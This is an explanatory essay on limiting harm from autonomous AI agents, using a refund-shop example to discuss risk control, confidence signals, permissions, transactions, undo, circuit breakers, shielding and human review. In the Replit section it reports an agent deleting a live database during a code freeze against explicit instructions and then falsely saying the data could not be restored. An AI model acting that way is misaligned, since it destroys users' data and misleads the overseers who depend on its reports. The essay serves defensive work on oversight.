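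Conformal risk control extends the guarantee from errors to losses of different sizes. Let $\lambda$ be the confidence the agent needs before it acts by itself, and let $L_i(\lambda)$ be the loss it would then cause on past claim $i$. The loss is zero if the agent abstains. If no loss can be larger than $B$, the shop chooses the lowest $\lambda$ for which

$$\frac{1}{n+1}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(\lambda) + B\right) \le \alpha.$$

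The formula adds $B$ because the loss on the next claim is unknown and could be as large as $B$. If the claims are exchangeable, the expected loss on the next one is at most $\alpha$. For example, with 999 past claims, a maximum loss of £100 and a target of £1 per claim, the shop would raise the threshold until the losses on the past claims totalled £900 or less.

This works because raising the threshold can never increase the loss on any claim. It can, however, increase the share of wrong decisions among those the agent makes, because passing a correct decision to a clerk leaves errors as a larger share of the rest. The basic method can't guarantee a limit on that share. It also limits only the average loss, so a target of £1 still allows an occasional loss of £100.

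### What changes when the system acts

The steps of an agent's run aren't exchangeable, because the first step starts from a customer's message and the fifteenth also depends on everything the agent has done since. Abstaining or asking a question mid-run also changes every later step. If the shop calculated its threshold from runs in which the agent never asked customers for a photograph, the threshold may not suit an agent that often does.

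Whole cases are more promising because the shop can test the complete procedure, including its questions and interruptions, on separate claims. But the cases stop being exchangeable if the returns policy changes or dishonest customers learn which stories get a refund.

Oh and colleagues propose predicting failure from the total uncertainty of a trajectory, which should be lower on average for successful runs than for failed ones. They argue that the measure should also distinguish actions that gather information from those that only commit the agent to its current belief.

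One test of existing uncertainty measures used GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 on shop and telecoms tasks from *τ²-bench*, a customer-service benchmark. Token-based measures and stated confidence, averaged over each run, predicted success poorly, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.69. In the telecoms tasks, uncertainty even fell more sharply towards the end of failed runs than of successful ones.

These results show why a new method is needed, but they aren't evidence that the proposed one works. Two problems look particularly hard. High entropy at a step may only mean that several actions would be equally good. The agent's model also assigns the customer's messages quite different probabilities than the model simulating the customer does, so its probabilities are a poor measure of how predictable the customer is. Progress is hard to measure because only 4 of the 44 agent benchmarks that Oh and colleagues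 surveyed evaluate every turn.

### Can early doubts predict failure?

*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent's confidence during a run predicts how the run will end. Five open models, with 27 billion to a trillion parameters, searched the web to answer difficult questions, with eight runs per question. At each step, the agent reported its confidence from 0 to 100.

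When the runs were complete, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85 and did better than the token-based measures for every combination of model and benchmark. It also did better than comparing the answers of all eight runs on two of the three benchmarks, though the researchers tested this on only two models.

Halfway through the runs, no measure had an average AUROC above 0.60, and even 90% of the way through, none reached 0.70. Combining the measures didn't help. Li and colleagues attribute this to what they call path switching, when an agent gives up one line of search and starts another. In one run, the agent was looking for a headmaster who had taught a Nobel laureate and later become an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% during searches it later abandoned, then rose to 95% after it found the right man.

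The researchers found such switches in 87% of runs on one benchmark. Confidence had almost no correlation with success before the last switch, but the correlation rose steadily afterward. The explanation is plausible, but agents also tend to have more evidence after their last switch, which alone could improve their confidence estimates.

The agents' final confidence distinguished successful runs from failed ones well but was poorly calibrated. Halfway through, the agents were 77% confident on average, but only 31% of the runs succeeded. At the end, their average confidence was still 65%.

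Suppose an operator treats any confidence below 90% as a sign of failure. About 62 of every 100 runs failed. Applied at the end of the runs, this rule would have caught about 47 of those failures and raised about 6 false alarms. Applied halfway through, it would have caught about 60, but it would also have interrupted more than 30 of the 38 runs that were going to succeed.

Even the final score, with an AUROC of 0.85, would be too weak for the refund shop, because the shop's agent fails much less often. If the rule caught failures and raised false alarms at the same rates there, it would catch 76 of the 100 monthly failures and also flag about 1,700 correct decisions. At £3.75 each, the reviews would cost about £6,600 and prevent £1,140 of harm. The same AUROC can still be useful on hard research questions, where failures are more common.

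Early confidence was more informative for programming. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, three of the models had AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.78 halfway through, so the claim in the paper's subtitle that early uncertainty can't predict failure in long-running agents is too general. Li and colleagues suggest that agents switch paths less when their commands change files, because earlier actions limit what they can do next.

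The researchers also compared two ways of using confidence on the research questions. One made the agent stop and reconsider whenever its confidence fell below 80% during a run. The other let the agent finish and, if its final confidence was below 90%, restarted it with a warning that its previous answer was probably wrong. For a similar number of steps, restarting gave more accurate answers on all three benchmarks for both models tested.

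A payment is harder to undo than a web search, so the shop should measure confidence after the agent has gathered evidence but before it sends any money. Neither paper tested whether confidence at that point predicts mistakes in customer service, so the shop would have to check this on its own cases.

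## How can the harm from the remaining failures be limited?

The shop can instruct the refund agent never to delete a customer's record. This makes a deletion less likely, but the softmax formula gives every token a probability above zero, so an instruction can't rule it out. If the chance of a deletion is one in a million at each step, and the agent takes 200,000 steps a month, the chance of at least one deletion is about 18% in a month and 91% in a year. If the agent's database account has no permission to delete records, the command will fail whatever the model samples, so the shop doesn't need to know how likely the model is to issue it.

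### Expected loss and worst-case loss

The expected loss is the average over many months, and the worst-case loss is the most the shop could lose in any one month. Suppose 20 of the agent's 100 monthly failures are wrong payouts averaging £40. The expected loss from them is £800 a month. But some orders cost up to £5,000, so 20 wrong payouts could in principle cost £100,000. If the software passes every refund above £100 to a clerk, the 20 payouts can cost at most £2,000.

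A cap can greatly reduce the worst-case loss while barely changing the expected loss. If one wrong payout in 1,000 is for £5,000 and the rest average £35, the large ones add only about £100 to the average monthly loss. Without the cap, though, the shop would lose £5,000 at once about every four years.

The £2,000 figure still depends on the failure rate, because it assumes 20 wrong payouts. If a bad edit to the policy text caused 2,000, the shop could lose £200,000 without a single refund above the cap. A software fault that repeated one £100 refund 50 times would cost as much as the £5,000 payment the cap was meant to prevent. The shop therefore needs a limit on the total as well. If the agent can pay out at most $D$ a day and somebody stops it within $t$ days of a fault appearing, then

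$$\text{worst-case loss} = D \times t,$$

whatever the failure rate.

The daily limit has to leave room for valid refunds. Suppose the agent makes 5,000 refunds a month averaging £30, which is about £5,000 a day. A limit of £8,000 would cover most busy days. If every payment went to the wrong person and a manager stopped the agent within two days, the shop would lose at most £16,000. If nobody noticed for a month, the shop could lose £240,000. Reaching the limit should therefore set off an alarm, although errors that keep the total below £8,000 wouldn't trigger it and could continue for longer.

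### The deleted database at Replit

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with an AI agent from the coding platform Replit. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted the live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It did so during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the live system. According to SaaStr, the agent's instructions had included eleven warnings in capital letters.

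The freeze existed only as text in the conversation. The app used a single database for testing and for live data, and the agent had permission to change it. SaaStr adds that Replit's design made a true freeze impossible to enforce. The agent also claimed that the data couldn't be restored, but Lemkin restored them himself. (When questioned, the agent replied that it had panicked. A model generates such an explanation after the event, so it is weak evidence of the cause.)

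Replit responded by giving each app separate development and production databases. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the change was meant "to prevent this categorically", according to Tom's Hardware. Replit's current documentation states that the agent can edit the development database but not the production one. For most apps it can read live data, but only from a read-only copy.

The agent's work can still affect live data indirectly. When a user publishes a new version of an app, Replit updates the structure of the production database to match the agent's changes to the development database. If the agent has removed a column, publishing could delete the live data in it. Replit flags such changes, lets the user test them on a temporary copy, and applies them only after the user approves.

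### Permissions, checks and limits

Replit's separation of the databases follows the principle of least privilege, which is to give a program only the permissions its task requires. The refund agent needs to read orders and request payments, but not to change prices or customers' bank details. Least privilege limits the kinds of harm an agent can do. It can't prevent misuse of a permission the agent needs, and it fails if somebody sets the permissions wrongly. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that misconfigured test environments had let some of its models reach the real systems of outside organisations.

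Validation means checking each proposed action before the software carries it out. Before issuing a refund, for example, a program can compare the amount with the recorded price. It can also confirm that the order belongs to the customer and that the money will go back to the card used for the purchase, but a refund that passes every check can still be wrong.

Spending limits restrict only how much money the agent can pay out, and rate limits restrict only how many actions it can take in a given time.

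Hydari and colleagues suggest sorting an agent's actions into green, yellow and red to decide which limits apply. The agent may carry out green actions, such as routing support tickets, by itself because they are reversible and have little impact. It may carry out yellow actions, such as scheduling payments to suppliers, within set limits on the amount and the recipient, but can only propose them beyond those limits. Red actions, such as writing to a production database, need a person's authorisation by default. For the refund agent, looking up an order would be green, a refund of up to £100 yellow and deleting a record red.

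### Holding actions back

Staging means preparing an action without letting it take effect yet. If the shop holds each refund for a day and finds 12 of the 20 wrong ones in that time, it loses money on only eight. The delay achieves nothing if nobody checks the refunds, and it makes 4,980 customers wait for money they are owed.

A database transaction makes a group of changes take effect together or not at all. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) extends the idea to an agent's task. The transaction's effects become final only if it meets the task's conditions. Otherwise, the system undoes the intermediate effects or compensates for them.

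Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, built a system of this kind and tested it. Their example is an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car and then emails a confirmation. If the flight booking fails, the other bookings should be cancelled and the email should never go out. Atomix puts a small program, called an adapter, between the agent and each tool, and handles three kinds of effect differently:

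- Reversible effects, such as a hotel reservation, happen at once. If the transaction fails, Atomix cancels them in reverse order.
- Bufferable effects, such as changes to a local file, wait until the transaction commits.
- Irreversible effects, such as emails and money transfers, also wait. The agent receives only a notice that the call is in a queue.

The researchers created 500 situations in which an email should not go out, for example because a tool had failed or the agent had used outdated information. They compared several ways of handling them:

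| Method | Emails wrongly sent, out of 500 |
| --- | --- |
| No transaction | 500 |
| Compensating afterwards | 400 |
| Restoring the agent's saved state and repeating the calls | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix with the email labelled as the wrong kind of effect | 300 |

Compensation did badly because nobody can unsend an email. Restoring the agent's saved state doesn't affect an email already sent, and repeating the calls can send it again. Two older methods also sent no invalid emails once the researchers had set them up for the email tool, so Atomix's main advantage here is that it takes less programming. Every method delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out.

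In another test, GPT-4.1 worked on 30 retail tasks from *τ-bench* while 30% of its tool calls were deliberately made to fail. With Atomix, 57% of the tasks succeeded without leaving duplicates or half-finished changes. Restoring the saved state did about as well, at 53%, and the other six methods scored between 0% and 7%.

These results concern faults in carrying out a task, not bad decisions. If the refund agent wrongly approves a claim and every tool works, the transaction commits and the refund is paid. Mohammadi and colleagues leave the decision to be judged by a separate check, which a developer can attach just before the commit. Their protection covers only calls made through the adapters, and it depends on correct labels, as the last row of the table shows. If a transaction contains two irreversible actions, the first may succeed and the second fail.

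*Cordon* (2026) follows a similar rule. A transaction may commit only if it is valid, its external effects are still pending, and the system can restore its local state. Once an effect has reached the outside world, the system can only record it for audit or try to compensate for it.

### What can be undone

According to *Revisable by Design* (2026), software can always cut an agent's context back to an earlier point, but it can restore the state of the world only in part. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three requirements for restoring a state exactly: the earlier state must have been recorded in full, whoever is undoing the action must be able to write that state back without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the changed state.

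A refund to the wrong customer meets only the first requirement. The shop has a record of the payment, but it can't take the money back on its own, and the customer may already have spent it. If the agent emails someone's address to a stranger, the stranger will still know the address after the shop restores its data from a backup.

Restoring a saved copy can also destroy later work. In tests by Waghmare and Sufi, restoring the copy recovered a file's original text but erased edits that another person had made after the agent's. Merging the versions kept those edits when they were in a separate paragraph, but left overlapping edits unresolved. Similarly, restoring last night's copy of the shop's database would delete today's orders. Neon, a database supplier to Replit, describes reducing this risk by opening the old version as a separate preview before changing the live one.

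An error may be impossible to undo if nobody discovers it before the backups expire. Neon's system can return to any point within a limited window, and Replit permanently deletes a removed production database after seven days.

An agent may not know whether there is anything to undo. Suppose it requests a refund and the payment goes through, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. If the agent tries again, it may pay twice. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this fault on 12 workflows, including subscription renewals and wire transfers. It ran each trial once normally and once with a lost confirmation, for a total of 2,880 pairs.

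The agents succeeded in 83.5% of the normal runs. When a normal run succeeded, the matching run with the fault also succeeded only 46.7% of the time. Simply retrying caused duplicate effects, such as a second charge, in 53% of trials. The main tests used small models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, but commercial models reportedly showed the same gap.

An idempotency key is a label that stays the same when a program repeats a request, so the server can recognise the repeat and ignore it. Only three of the 12 services supported such keys. On those three, every agent that could do the task without the fault also recovered from it, and there were no duplicates. But attaching keys on all 12 services reduced the share of trials with duplicates only from 53% to 45%, because most services ignored them. The shop should find out whether its payment provider supports these keys before it lets the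 agent retry a payment.

*Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that run continuously and found that only 27 included a rollback mechanism. *EvoUndo* (2026) describes an earlier system by Patil and colleagues, GoEX, that combines undo with limits on damage. Combining them is sensible because a limit can still help when an action is irreversible.

### Gradual release and automatic stops

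When the shop changes the agent's model or instructions, it can send a small share of requests to the new version first. Suppose the new version fails on 10% of requests instead of 1%. If it handles every request for a month, it will fail 1,000 times. If it handles 5% of them, it will fail about 50 times, and the shop will probably notice well before the month ends. After a week, the new version will have failed on about 12 of its roughly 117 requests, while the old version would have failed on about one of them.

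Gradual release limits how many people a new fault can affect before somebody finds it. It works poorly for rare failures, because the 500 requests in the trial month would probably not trigger one, and the shop would then release the fault to everyone.

A circuit breaker stops the agent automatically when a measured quantity crosses a threshold. Hydari and colleagues also suggest a milder response, in which the system reduces the agent's autonomy until someone has retested it. The refund agent makes about seven refunds an hour, so the shop could set the breaker to stop it after 40 in one hour. With the £100 cap on each refund, the shop could then lose at most £4,000 in that hour.

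The breaker needs a measure that the software can count immediately, so it has to count all refunds, because nobody knows at the time which ones are wrong. Twenty wrong payouts spread over a month would never trigger it, but 300 valid claims in one morning after a courier strike probably would. The agent would then stop just when customers needed it most, so the shop needs clerks who can take over.

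### Shielding

Engineers chose all of these limits by judgment. In reinforcement learning, researchers have developed a way to derive such limits mathematically. A shield is a separate program that checks each action the learning system proposes and replaces unsafe actions with safe ones.

*Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that researchers write the safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language for describing sequences of events. For example, a rule might forbid taking the same action three times in a row. An algorithm then uses the rule and a simplified model of the environment to find which actions could make a violation unavoidable.

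Suppose a cart is 4 metres from a wall and moving at 2 metres per second. Each second it can raise or lower its speed by 1 or keep it the same, and it then moves at the new speed. If it speeds up to 3, it will be 1 metre from the wall. The slowest it can go in the next second is 2, so it will crash. If it stays at 2, it will be 2 metres away and can slow to 1 and then stop. The shield therefore blocks speeding up. A check for immediate collisions would have allowed speeding up, because the crash would come a second later.

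This protection doesn't depend on how the system learns or how often it proposes something dangerous. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* developed the method, and shields even improved learning in most of its experiments. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) reviews the method as a way to prove safety both during learning and in use.

The proof is about the model, but the real environment may differ from it. If the floor is wet and the cart's first attempt to brake has no effect, the cart will hit the wall even though the shield allowed its action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) states that the method's main downside is its need for an approximate model of which actions are unsafe, and argues that this need is unavoidable when the allowed actions depend on the state of the environment.

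*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) extends shields to uncertain environments using Markov decision processes, which assign a probability to each possible result of an action. Such a model could include a 1% chance that the brakes fail, but if the true chance is 5%, the calculated risk will be too low.

The shop could build a shield to enforce the rule that a customer never gets back more than the price of an order. But the shield can fail if its model leaves out refunds made by the customer's bank. If the bank had already refunded an £80 order, the shop's records would show no refund, and the shield would allow another £80. The shop couldn't build a shield for many other decisions, such as whether a scratch on a table justifies a refund, because nobody has a formal model of them.

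### Human approval

A clerk can judge the scratched table, but if a clerk has to approve everything the agent does, the number of approvals quickly becomes a problem. Waghmare and Sufi applied an approval rule to 1,209 recorded runs that contained no attack. The rule required approval for actions that weren't fully reversible and for some that could send data outside. It would have required 1,904 approvals, about 1.6 per run.

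At that rate, the refund agent's 10,000 requests would produce about 15,700 approval requests a month. If each took two minutes, answering them would take about 525 hours, more than three full-time jobs. Waghmare and Sufi counted the approval requests but didn't ask anyone to answer them, so their study doesn't show how many mistakes people would catch.

Stadelmann and colleagues cite research by Parasuraman and Manzey on automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output even when it is wrong. People become complacent when a system seems reliable, and a heavy workload or time pressure can lead them to approve its output without checking it. If the refund agent is right 99% of the time, a clerk who approves everything without looking will also be right 99% of the time, so the problem won't show up in the approval records. The shop could test for it by mixing in some cases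 with known mistakes and counting how many the clerk catches.

Stadelmann and colleagues argue that people must stay actively involved when AI is used for decisions with severe consequences, particularly in the military, but they don't think a person's presence is enough. Oversight is most likely to help when reviewers can judge the output independently and have time to check it. It can do harm when it causes delay or when overconfident reviewers override correct outputs. They base these conditions on earlier research and report no new experiment.

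Since people can't check everything, Stadelmann and colleagues recommend concentrating on anomalies, borderline cases and irreversible decisions. They also suggest requiring an active step, such as a cross-check or a second reviewer. For the refund agent, the £100 cap already selects some of the cases to review. If 100 refunds a month exceed the cap and each review takes five minutes, a clerk needs about eight hours a month. The clerk could look at the photograph and the policy before seeing the agent's recommendation, which should make it easier to disagree with it.

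The argument for human involvement is strongest when nothing else can limit the harm. The shop can cap each refund at £100 and accept that some smaller refunds will be wrong. A commander can't cap the harm of attacking the wrong building, and no one can reverse it, so careful human judgment may be the last safeguard. That judgment can work only if the person has independent information and enough time to use it. Adding an approval button won't make the decision safe if the system acts too fast for that.
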